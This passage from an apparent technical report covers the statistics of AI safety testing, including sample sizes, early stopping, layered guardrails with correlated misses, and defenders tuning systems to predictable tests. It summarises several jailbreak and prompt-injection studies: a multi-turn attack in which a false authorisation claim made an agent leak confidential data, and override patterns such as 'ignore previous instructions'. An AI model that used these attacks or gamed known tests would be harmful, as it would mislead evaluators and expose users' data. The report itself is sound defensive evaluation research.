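Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age group. A chatbot's subgroups might be languages. If a tester spreads 3,000 clean tests evenly over ten languages, each language has only 300 tests and a bound of 1%.

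The bound is too low if the tests aren't independent. Five generations from each of 43 prompts make 215 responses, but if each prompt either always fails or never does, those responses count as only 43 tests, and the bound is about 7%. The bound is also too low if the scorer misses failures. The scorer in Broadwater and Broadwater caught 76% of the failures that the human reviewer found. With that scorer, 215 responses with no detected failures would give a bound of 1.8%.

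Even a correct bound on the failure rate covers only the kind of prompt the tester sampled, and attackers don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer every time. A test of 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of including none of these, and the tester would then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of the kind of prompt sampled fail. But an attacker who finds or is told one of the failing prompts can succeed every time. To estimate the risk from attackers, a tester has to search for weaknesses deliberately and report how much effort the search took.

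Ordinary users can also send prompts that were not in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes forecasts that use the riskiest results in a test to predict the worst results after release. On toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the forecasts were too low for all 11 models.

Very low failure rates are expensive to establish, since showing that fewer than one response in 10,000 fails takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when no failures appear, the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero on the failure rate, so the result can't distinguish a system that never fails from one that rarely does.

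A company testing its own model can use fewer samples to estimate how often a rare failure occurs on a particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal state to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the responses to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. Outside testers usually don't have the access this requires.

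### More prompts or more repeats

To measure an average failure rate, a tester should usually run more prompts instead of more repeats. The measured rate is uncertain because some prompts fail more often than others, and because responses to the same prompt vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that combines the two. For m prompts with k generations each, it is:

variance = (B + W ÷ k) ÷ m

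B is the variance in failure rates between prompts, and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. If the tester can afford T generations in total, m equals T ÷ k, and the formula becomes:

variance = (k × B + W) ÷ T

Since k multiplies B, every extra repeat makes the average less precise unless all prompts have the same failure rate. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result for a different measurement, whose variance for a fixed number of responses is lowest with one response per prompt.

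In an invented example, 20% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 10%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 generations.

| Prompts and generations | 95% margin of error | Prompts seen to fail | Share of clean-looking prompts that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | ±1.9 points | 100 | 11% |
| 500 prompts, twice each | ±2.2 points | 75 | 6% |
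| 200 prompts, five times each | ±3.1 points | 39 | 0.8% |
| 100 prompts, ten times each | ±4.2 points | 20 | Almost none |

Running each prompt once gives the most precise average and finds the most failing prompts. But 11% of the prompts that pass that single run can still fail on another. This matters if the tester has to decide whether particular prompts are safe, for example when checking that a fix worked.

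*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new questions first and then new wordings of the same questions.

Repeats become worthwhile when new prompts are expensive. If a prompt costs c to write and check, and each generation costs g, the most efficient number of generations per prompt is:

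k = √((W ÷ B) × (c ÷ g))

In the example above, W ÷ B is 1.25. If a prompt costs 20 times as much as a generation, k is five. Guardrails can lower k by making each generation more expensive. If the cost per generation rose by 65%, as token use did in the blogger's test described earlier, k would be about four.

A tester may also have already run every prompt on a fixed list. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If only the list matters, more repeats keep improving the estimate. If the tester wants to draw conclusions about other prompts, repeats can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only m prompts. In an example from Miller where failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, going from one repeat to two cuts the variance by a third, and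 no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts would cut it by half.

A tester can run every prompt once and repeat only some of them to see how consistent the system is. If the repeated runs usually agree, the tester can be more confident that the other prompts would also give the same result if repeated. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tried this with recorded results from 880 coding tasks, using one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this method gave narrower confidence intervals on average than choosing the same number of runs (1,100) at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The gain would probably be smaller for a system whose guardrails often change their verdict on the same prompt.

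Whichever split the tester chooses, the margin of error has to account for related prompts. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one from the simple calculation. Attack tests have a similar structure when many prompts disguise the same harmful request.

Adding a second scorer may be a better use of money than adding prompts or repeats. Messing had three models score 141 responses to safety prompts, and differences involving the choice of scorer accounted for 73% of the variation. According to Messing's projections, using three scorers and three wordings of the scoring prompt would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Keeping the three scorers but using five wordings and scoring everything eight times would cost 120 times as much as one of each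 and reduce the error by only another 5%. The repeats rescored the same responses, so they don't show how much generating new responses would help.

### Choosing which prompts to repeat

A tester can run every prompt a few times and then repeat only those most likely to have a failure that the first runs missed. Larsen's results suggest that a prompt's topic helps identify them. Verdicts were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted text but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

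Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the first five generations to predict failures from a prompt's text, then ranked the 4,923 prompts that hadn't yet failed on Qwen. The top 10% contained 25% of the prompts that failed in the 150-generation run, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Gemma 3n E4B, which failed much less often, the top 10% contained 19%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well, finding 24% for Qwen and 17% for Gemma.

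A random choice of prompts is a weak comparison, though. Running 493 prompts 150 times takes about as many generations as running all 4,923 another 15 times. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 15 generations, so spreading the generations evenly could find about as many of these prompts as the ranking did. The ranking has a clearer advantage when failures are rarer.

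### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Testers usually set the number of repeats before they start. In August 2026, UK AISI released optstop, a free tool that can end a test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* gives a shorter account.

As results arrive, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with a given probability, 97% by default. It stops the test when the interval is narrower than a limit the tester sets. With a limit of five percentage points, an estimate of 50% would have an interval of roughly 47.5% to 52.5%. It can also stop the test when further results barely narrow the interval. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

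The tool applies these rules to each item (a prompt or task) and to each group of items, such as all the tasks in one benchmark. A statistical model estimates a separate success rate for each item but assumes that rates within a group are related, so the estimate for an item with few results also draws on results from the rest of its group. Each item remains eligible for testing until its own results or those of its group are precise enough.

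Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials (200 items with ten repeats). Every planned trial was run while the tool recorded where it would have stopped, so the full and early-stopped scores came from the same results. Stopping early would have avoided 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

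| Type of score | Trials saved | Items never run, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59–84% | None |
| Grades from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 0–48 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 58–146 |

The savings were smallest on average for pass-or-fail scores, because each result carries less information. Most attack tests use this kind of score. A tester who plans only two generations per prompt would also save less than one who plans ten.

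### Using optstop in a safety test

The nine settings used benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. None involved attacks or guardrails, so the savings may not carry over to safety tests.

Safety tests also need greater precision when failures are rare. A five-point interval is narrow for a model that answers 83% of questions correctly, but it is five times the failure rate of a system that fails 1% of the time. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so a five-point limit becomes a one-point limit.

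This caution never took effect in the nine settings, because the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch checked it separately on artificial data with a success rate of about 1%. Without the extra caution, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the actual 0.65% in that data. With it, optstop stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

That check made the tool cautious below a threshold of 10% instead of the default 1%. The early estimate of 2.7% was above 1%, so if optstop compares that estimate with the default threshold, it might stop early in the very case the caution is meant for. A safety tester should therefore consider raising the threshold, and can first try the settings on artificial data with a known failure rate.

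The caution also applies only to low scores. If a tester scores safe responses as one, a system that is safe 99.5% of the time has a high score and gets no extra testing. Scoring successful attacks as one instead avoids this.

For very rare failures, the 3/n bound is a better guide than optstop's interval. For pass-or-fail scores, optstop's statistical model can't assign an item a rate below 0.25%, while 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 0.1%. Its intervals can also be too narrow. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A tester who needs to show a rate below 0.1% should run the 3,000 tests even if optstop recommends stopping sooner.

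An item can stay eligible and still never run. In four of the nine settings, optstop would have stopped with 48 to 146 of the 200 items still unrun. Skipping them barely changed the average, but in a safety test one of them could be the only prompt that gets through. A tester looking for individual failures should run every prompt at least once before letting the tool stop.

The method also requires that the items in each group be comparable and that they be tested in random order. Starting with the attacks most likely to succeed would make the order non-random, so a tester who uses an adaptive order should keep those results separate. Grouping items by attack type and language prevents many clean results in English from ending the tests in another language.

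AISI suggests trying optstop first on finished results, then alongside a full run, and only then letting it stop tests. The first two steps save nothing, but they show whether the tool would have missed failures on the tester's own system.

### Testing with fewer prompts

Other methods save money by choosing a small set of informative prompts. Pilditch cites one by Li and colleagues that cut the number of items by up to 90%. Many of these methods use item response theory, which comes from the design of exams. For a safety test, a common version of its formula would be:

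chance of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(v − d)))

Here v is how vulnerable the system is, d is how hard it is to make the prompt succeed, and a is how sharply the prompt separates weak systems from strong ones. If P is the chance that the system fails, the information from one response is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. A prompt that works half the time gives about 13 times as much information as one with the same a that works 2% of the time.

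Such a method requires values of a and d for every prompt. These values come from earlier tests on other systems, and new safety tests often lack them. The method also gives low priority to prompts that almost never succeed, although one success on such a prompt may be what the tester most needs to know about.

Values measured without guardrails can be misleading once a company adds them. The formula gives each system a single level of vulnerability, which implies that a safer system resists every kind of prompt better. But guardrails stop some kinds of attack better than others, as the changed ranking of attacks under LlamaGuard showed. No published study appears to have tested how well values from an unguarded system apply to a guarded one.

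Suppose a list has 20 role-play prompts that succeed 50% of the time on the bare model and 80 prompts in a less common language that succeed 10% of the time. A tester keeps only the role-play prompts because they are the most informative. The company then adds an input rail that stops almost all role-play but doesn't recognise the other language. The role-play prompts now succeed 1% of the time. If all the prompts have the same a, the formula predicts a success rate of about 0.1% for the other 80, but their actual rate is still 10%. The success rate across the full list is 8.2%, but the tester would estimate 0.3%.

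A random sample of the list avoids this problem because it needs no earlier measurements, but it gives less information per prompt. A tester who prefers the informative set can also test a random sample of the prompts left out. In this example, testing 50 of the other 80 prompts would produce about five failures. The formula predicts almost none, so this result would be enough to show that the old values no longer apply.

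## Testing the layers separately or the whole system at once

Component tests, which send prompts to a single layer, are much cheaper than end-to-end tests of the whole system. Using the invented costs from earlier, running an attack against the input rail alone costs 0.1 units, while a prompt that passes every layer and reaches the scorer costs 1.75. The component test needs no scorer because the tester already knows that every prompt is an attack and only has to check whether the rail blocks it. A budget of 175 units pays for 1,750 of these component tests, but only 100 end-to-end tests if every prompt reaches the scorer.

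### What a component test shows

Testing layers separately can show which ones stop attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. A search program looked for attacks suited to each safeguard. Its attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and only 3% of the time with a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. With five of the other six safeguards, they succeeded 72% to 75% of the time. An end-to-end test of this system would have found few failures, but it would not have shown that most of the layers had almost no effect on the attacks.

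That 3% applies to one kind of attack. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, 19% got past the guard model, even though this method tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

A high block rate can also mislead. On Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, an activation classifier blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. This barely changed the results, because Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. Tests can also underrate a guardrail if they count an attack as successful when it got through only because rewriting had made it harmless. Kramár and colleagues avoided this in their tests of Gemini's activation classifiers. They counted a success only if the attack got past the classifier and the answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. This method is more reliable, but it also requires running the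 main model and a scorer.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The share that gets past all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the layers share a blind spot covering 5% of attacks, such as a language that none of them handles. Each layer still misses 10% in its own component test, made up of the blind spot and about 5.3% of all other attacks. The share that gets past all three is:

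0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

Out of 10,000 attacks, about 501 get through instead of 10. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would still let 500 through. More generally, *SAGE* (2026) finds that adding layers can't guarantee a miss rate below the share of attacks in the blind spot.

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent.

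Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect for checks on AI agents' actions. The test used 560 actions that a system should block, such as deleting a production database. One layer had 174 rules that match patterns in text, and the others were in-line judges.

| Pair of layers | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
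| Pattern rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges from one company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplying worked for the rules and the judge but was wrong by a factor of nearly five for the two judges. Yang converts results like these into an effective number of layers:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the two judges this is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. Using models from different companies helped little. Pairs of a DeepSeek judge and another company's judge were equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.4 independent layers.

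A layer can also do better on its own test without improving the whole system. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

These figures count an action as caught if a judge refers it to a person. One judge often did this. Its miss rate was 1.4% with referrals counted as catches and 9.8% without them. The higher rate applies to a system where nobody reads the referrals.

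The good result for rules plus a judge may not hold elsewhere. The standard rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they weren't written for. Nobody in the study tried to evade the checks, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

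### What separate tests miss

A more careful tester could count the requests on which every layer failed in its own test, rather than multiply the layers' failure rates. This accounts for layers that fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed used this method on their six safeguards other than the guard model and predicted an attack success rate of 47%. When they attacked the six together, the rate was 57%.

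Randomness in the attacks could explain much of that gap. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, but the correlation between them implies that both succeeded on only about 67%. Combining separate runs therefore lowers the measured success rate by about seven percentage points even without safeguards, close to the gaps of seven to nine points that the researchers found for pairs of safeguards. The comparison shows that combining separate results can make a system look safer than it is, but it doesn't prove that the layers interfered with one another.

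Harmless prompts give clearer evidence of interference. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself, and the number was the same in all three runs. Two of the safeguards can together cause refusals that neither causes alone, because both change what the main model reads. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the answers.

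### Running the cheap check first

A tester can combine component and end-to-end tests in a funnel:

1. Run every attack prompt through the input rail alone.
2. Record the prompts it blocks as failed attacks and set them aside.
3. Send the others through the full system, with the input rail still on, and score the answers.
4. Divide the number of successful attacks by the number of prompts at the start.

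Suppose the rail blocks 700 of 1,000 prompts and 15 of the other 300 produce harmful answers. The attack success rate for the whole system is 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5%. Among only the prompts that get past the rail, it is 15 out of 300, or 5%.

The funnel doesn't always save money. A system that runs its input rail before the main model already keeps blocked prompts from reaching that model, at an average of 0.595 units per prompt in the earlier example. Adding a separate funnel would raise the average to 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.625, because prompts that pass go through the rail twice. The funnel does save money if the main model starts writing before the rail has finished, since each prompt could then cost up to 1.33 units without it. It also saves time if the service limits requests and the tester has a copy of the rail, because only 300 prompts need to be sent to the service.

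Testing the rail separately loses nothing if each attack is a single fixed message, the rail always gives the same verdict on the same text, it reads the same text as in the live system, and no later layer can undo its blocks. A keyword filter in front of a chatbot with no memory meets these conditions, but many systems don't.

A rail can give different verdicts on the same prompt. If it blocks a prompt four times out of five, a single run will usually remove that prompt from the test, although a user who sent it a few times would probably get through. Verdicts can vary even when the tester tries to prevent it. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model always choosing the most likely next token, and 6.3% of the responses still changed because grouping the prompts differently slightly altered the arithmetic. Yang found that 10% to 16% of verdicts changed when judges read actions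 one at a time instead of about ten per call. A tester who groups prompts to save money may therefore get different verdicts from the live system's.

*GreyZone* (2026) describes a multi-turn attack on an application with several AI agents. One agent rejected the attacker's first request but accepted a later message claiming authorisation. The attacker then had it contact another agent, and confidential information leaked. A funnel would have recorded the rejected request as a failed attack and ended the test.

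An attacker can learn from a refusal and rewrite the prompt. A funnel that drops the original prompt after a refusal measures how the system handles a fixed list of prompts, which may be much easier to handle than a person who keeps trying.

Some rails read the request together with the documents that the system has retrieved. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. As input rails, the models changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average when passages were added, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single passage caused most of the effect. As output rails, the models changed 8.4% of their verdicts. The second most stable model as an input rail was the least stable as an output rail, so testers need to check a rail in the position where it will run. A funnel can also miss attacks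 hidden in documents, because the user's request may be harmless.

A tester who isn't sure the conditions hold can send a random sample of the blocked prompts through the full system. The sample has to be fairly large. If 50 of the 700 blocked prompts produce no failures, the rest could still contain up to about 40, more than the 15 already found. If 300 produce none, the rest could contain up to about five.

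### A layer that the test never reached

Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, tested a four-layer defence for a programming tutor. The attackers are students who want the full solution instead of a hint. The test used 480 invented queries in English and Brazilian Portuguese, of which 369 were attacks and 111 ordinary questions.

The defence starts with 30 text patterns that catch requests such as "ignore previous instructions". Other layers check the structure of the tutor's output and separate the student's text from the system's instructions. The fourth layer monitors the whole session for repeated blocked requests or very rapid queries. Maiorano compared this defence with Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

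| Defence | Mean latency | Attacks that got through | Ordinary questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 0.03 ms | 69.7% | 0% |
| Four-layer defence | 2.50 ms | 46.3% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 74 ms | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 1,471 ms | 0% | 16.2% |

NeMo Guardrails cost $12.50 per 1,000 queries and handled less than one query a second. At those rates, garak's default scan of 80,000 requests would cost $1,000 and take about 33 hours if the tester sent one request at a time. The four-layer defence would take just over three minutes, with no charges for model calls. These figures exclude the cost and time of running the tutor itself. The choice of setting mattered as well as the choice of product. A looser NeMo setting blocked none of the ordinary questions and let through 2.4% of attacks.

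Almost all of the 2.50 milliseconds came from the output-structure and text-marking layers. The session layer took 0 milliseconds and blocked no attacks, but only because the test never exercised it. Each query stood alone, with no session in which a student could be blocked and try again, so the results don't show that the layer is useless or adds no delay. Maiorano states this limit clearly, but someone who saw only the chart of latency by layer could conclude that this fourth layer adds protection without delay. The 46.3% and the 2.50 milliseconds describe a defence with its session layer untested. Testing that layer would require sequences of queries with realistic timing, and so many more requests.

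Maiorano also sent the 171 of 369 attacks (46%) that got past the defence to a working tutor. A filter run by the model's provider stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. A pattern-based scorer found no leaked solutions in the tutor's answers, though such a scorer can miss subtle leaks. Even if it missed none, finding no leaks in 369 attacks rules out only success rates above about 0.8%, and only for single messages.

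In this case the component test was still worth running because it revealed a weakness that the end-to-end result didn't show. The defence let through 25% of English attacks but 73% of Portuguese ones, including every Portuguese attack that asked the tutor to play another role. The provider's filter and the tutor made up for this weakness, but the Portuguese attacks might start to work if the company changed its provider or its model.

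### Cheap stand-ins for a full test

Some methods try to predict the result of a full test without running it. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that reads a model's internal states without having the model write an answer. It runs the model on prepared conversations and records the model's state just before each reply. The conversations include ordinary ones, harmful requests made plainly, jailbreaks, and jailbreaks with a standard refusal inserted as the reply.

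N-GLARE then works out which internal states are typical of ordinary conversations and measures the angle at which each conversation moves away from them. It compares the distributions of these angles across the kinds of conversation. A model gets a good score if jailbreaks look clearly different from ordinary conversations and stay distinct from refusals throughout.

Lin and colleagues tried this on more than 40 models. The ranking by score agreed closely with a ranking from 21 kinds of attack test with over 7,000 cases, and they report savings of more than 99% in both tokens and running time. Part of the token saving comes from counting one pass through the model as one token, although the model has to read the whole conversation. The saving in running time is therefore more informative, but both savings are larger because the attack conversations were ready-made, while the conventional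 test had to generate its own.

The ranking also depends on which attack conversations the tester uses. Rankings from different sets of conversations had an average Kendall's τ of 0.54, which means that any two rankings ordered about 23% of model pairs differently, on average.

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't give a failure rate. Models that fail on 1%, 2% and 4% of attacks have the same ranking as models that fail on 20%, 40% and 80%. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know roughly how often it fails, but N-GLARE's score measures how far apart internal states are, not how often the model gives harmful answers. The ranking it reproduces may also be flawed, because *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that attack success rates measure safety only under certain conditions.

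N-GLARE also can't detect external rails, so a chatbot would get the same score with its rails on or off. An input rail that blocks a request leaves the main model's internal states unchanged, and an output rail has nothing to check if the model writes no answer. Because the method needs access to the model's internal states, it is better suited to a developer comparing versions of a main model during training than to an outside tester. In experiments that trained a model to be less safe, the score changed before the model's behaviour did in about three quarters of runs, so a developer could use a drop in the score to decide when to run a full test.

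In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) used attacks that need little computation to predict how often a large collection of more demanding attacks would succeed. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 and a linear correlation of 0.87 with the full results, and took about a thousandth of the computation. One of the faster methods is to ask the harmful question directly, which a tester can also do with a whole layered system, including its guardrails. But the study measured these correlations for models, not layered systems. A guardrail that blocks plain questions but misses disguised ones would make the predictions unreliable, so a tester would need to run some full tests on the guarded system to check them.

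### Getting a failure rate from a stand-in

A tester can combine a stand-in with a small number of full tests to estimate a failure rate. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the method for cheap scorers checked against a few reliable labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a version for testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. Applied to a stand-in for end-to-end tests, the formula is:

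failure rate = full-test rate in the sample + λ × (stand-in rate on all prompts − stand-in rate in the sample)

Suppose the stand-in predicts failure on 6% of 10,000 prompts. The tester runs the full system on 500 of them, chosen at random, and it fails on 4%. The stand-in had predicted failure on 7% of those 500, so the sample was slightly riskier than the whole list. With λ set to 1, the estimated failure rate of the full system is 4% + (6% − 7%) = 3%. The weight λ should be smaller when the stand-in is less reliable.

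The benefit depends on how well the stand-in predicts the result for each prompt. With a correlation of 0.7, the 500 full tests would be about as precise as 930 without the stand-in, but with a correlation of 0.3, they would be only about as precise as 550. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines this correction with a way of choosing which prompts to test in full, instead of sampling them at random. N-GLARE can't be used this way because it gives one score per model, not a prediction for each prompt.

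An input rail gives a verdict on every prompt, but that verdict is a poor stand-in when failures are rare. In the funnel example, 300 of 1,000 prompts got past the rail and only 15 succeeded, so the correlation between passing and succeeding is about 0.19. Using the verdict in the formula would reduce the variance by less than 4%. The funnel instead runs full tests only on prompts that pass the rail. If its conditions hold, this reduces the variance by about 70% compared with running the same number of full tests on randomly chosen prompts.

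## Judging whether a defender can exploit the tester's limited budget

The ways of saving money described so far assume that the defender doesn't adapt to the test. A defender who can predict which tests a tester will run, or limit the number of tests, may be able to pass without making the system much safer. Showing that this is possible is easy, but documenting a case is harder, and proving that the defender did it on purpose is harder still.

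An argument or a simulation is enough to show that a defender could exploit a tester's limited budget. Showing that one has done so requires finding a system that did better on the test than in ordinary use and linking the difference to the tester's limits. Proof that the defender intended this usually comes from internal documents or testimony. Outside testers see little more than the system's responses, so they can sometimes document the difference but can rarely show why it exists.

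### How a tester's limits can help a defender

Each limit in this table can help a defender, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Limit | How the defender gains | Innocent explanation | What would suggest otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow responses | The tester makes fewer attempts before the deadline | The checks take time, or the service is busy | The tester's account waits longer than ordinary accounts for the same prompts |
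| Rate limits | Large scans and long conversations don't finish | The company has to share out computing power and slow down attackers | Customers get higher limits on request, but known testers don't |
| Account suspensions | The test ends early, and other testers may never start | Test prompts look like real attacks | The company keeps the account closed after confirming who owns it |
| Short access | The slowest tests don't run | The final version was ready only just before launch | The final version was ready weeks earlier |
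| Fixes aimed only at public test sets | The system passes well-known tests but fails similar attacks | Public tests contain real attacks, so developers fix those first | The system fails far more often on new prompts of the same kind |

None of these observations proves intent, because fixes can also end up too narrow by accident. A developer who measures progress on a public test set will tend to keep whatever changes improve the score on that set.

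A tester can check for narrow fixes by writing new prompts. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2 of 200 public role-play prompts and on 16 of 200 new ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the new prompts might be harder. To find out, the tester can run both sets on a system released before the public set existed. If that system fails equally often on both, the new prompts probably aren't harder, and the chatbot's fixes are probably too narrow.

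### A small inspection game

Game theorists use the term "inspection game" for a situation in which an inspector can check only part of what another party does, and each side tries to anticipate the other. Suppose a chatbot faces 20 categories of attack and is weak against four of them. The tester can afford to test five categories and always notices a weakness in a category they test. If the tester picks the five at random and keeps them secret, the chance of finding at least one weak category is:

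1 − C(16, 5) ÷ C(20, 5) = 1 − 4,368 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 72%

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If extra safety layers raise the cost of testing so much that the tester can afford only three categories, the chance falls to 51%. If the defender knows in advance which categories will be tested and fixes only those, the chance is 0%.

| Test | Weak categories when the test starts | Chance of finding one |
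|---|---|---|
| Five secret categories | 4 | 72% |
| Three secret categories | 4 | 51% |
| One secret category | 4 | 20% |
| Five published categories | 3 on average | 0% |
| Fifteen published categories | 1 on average | 0% |
| Three published and two secret | 3.4 on average | 37% |

Publishing the list still does some good, because the defender has to fix any weaknesses in the listed categories. Listing 15 of the 20 categories removes three of the four weaknesses on average. But passing the test gives no information about the other five categories, so a published test is better for getting known problems fixed than for finding out how many remain.

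A small secret test can beat a larger published one if the defender is likely enough to tune the system to the published list. If the probability of tuning is q, testing five published categories finds a weakness with probability 72% × (1 − q). Testing three secret categories does better if q is above about 29%, and testing only one does better if q is above about 72%.

The size of a secret test also affects whether fixing weaknesses pays off for the defender. With five secret categories, a defender who fixes nothing has a 72% chance of being caught, so fixing all four weaknesses is worthwhile if each fix costs less than 18% of the loss from being caught. With three secret categories, each fix has to cost less than 13% of that loss. Layers that make testing more expensive can therefore weaken the incentive to fix problems, even if the defender added them for honest reasons.

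Real testers also miss weaknesses. If the tester noticed each weakness in a tested category only half the time, testing five secret categories would have about a 43% chance of finding at least one, instead of 72%.

### What random choice costs

Random selection makes it harder to compare one test with the next. Two random draws of five categories from 20 share 1.25 categories on average, and 19% of the time they share none. An unchanged system with four weak categories would pass one test and fail the other about 40% of the time. Someone who saw only the two results could mistake the difference for a real improvement or decline.

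A tester can reduce this problem by testing a fixed set of categories every time and adding a few chosen at random. Results on the fixed set show how the system changes over time, and results on the random categories show whether the defender's fixes work outside that set. To compare two versions of a system, the tester should run both on the same random categories before the defender learns which ones were chosen.

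Secrecy costs money too, because the tester has to prepare all 20 categories so that the defender can't tell which five will run. The secrecy may also last for only one test, because a company that hosts the system receives every test prompt on its servers and may keep a copy.

An unpredictable test is therefore more useful than a larger one when the defender could learn which problems will be tested, can fix those without fixing similar ones, and has a lot to gain or lose from the result. A developer's own team, tracking its weekly progress, will usually learn more from a larger fixed test.

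### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen designed diesel cars to pass a predictable emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

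Regulators tested diesel cars only in a laboratory, on a kind of treadmill. "Car makers know exactly how they are going to be evaluated," Dan Carder said in WVU Magazine's *double exposure* (2016). Carder directed the West Virginia University laboratory that discovered the high emissions. Its researchers drove three cars on ordinary roads in a study that cost $70,000.

Running the official test on more cars would not have helped. The EPA's own laboratory tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). But thousands of cars would also have passed on the same treadmill.

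The criminal investigation, rather than the high emissions, proved intent. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem, and Yacobucci notes that other diesel cars had exceeded emissions limits on the road without anyone accusing their makers of cheating. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Volkswagen engineer named Liang admitted that he and others designed the software after realising that their engine could not meet the US standards. The department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017) reports that the company itself pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to obstructing justice by destroying documents.

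The EPA responded by making its testing less predictable. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers to expect tests under other driving conditions in addition to the standard ones, and warned that these might take more time. Cook (2015) reported in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* that an EPA official refused to describe the new tests, saying of the manufacturers, "They don't need to know." The extra tests made cheating riskier, and the EPA could still compare cars using the standard ones.

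Volkswagen exploited the test's predictability, not its cost. The case is therefore good evidence that companies may tune products to known tests, but it offers little evidence about slow responses or rate limits.

### Research on manipulated audits

Most research on manipulated audits concerns fairness. An auditor queries a classifier, such as one that approves loans, and measures the demographic parity gap, which is the difference in how often two groups get a positive answer.

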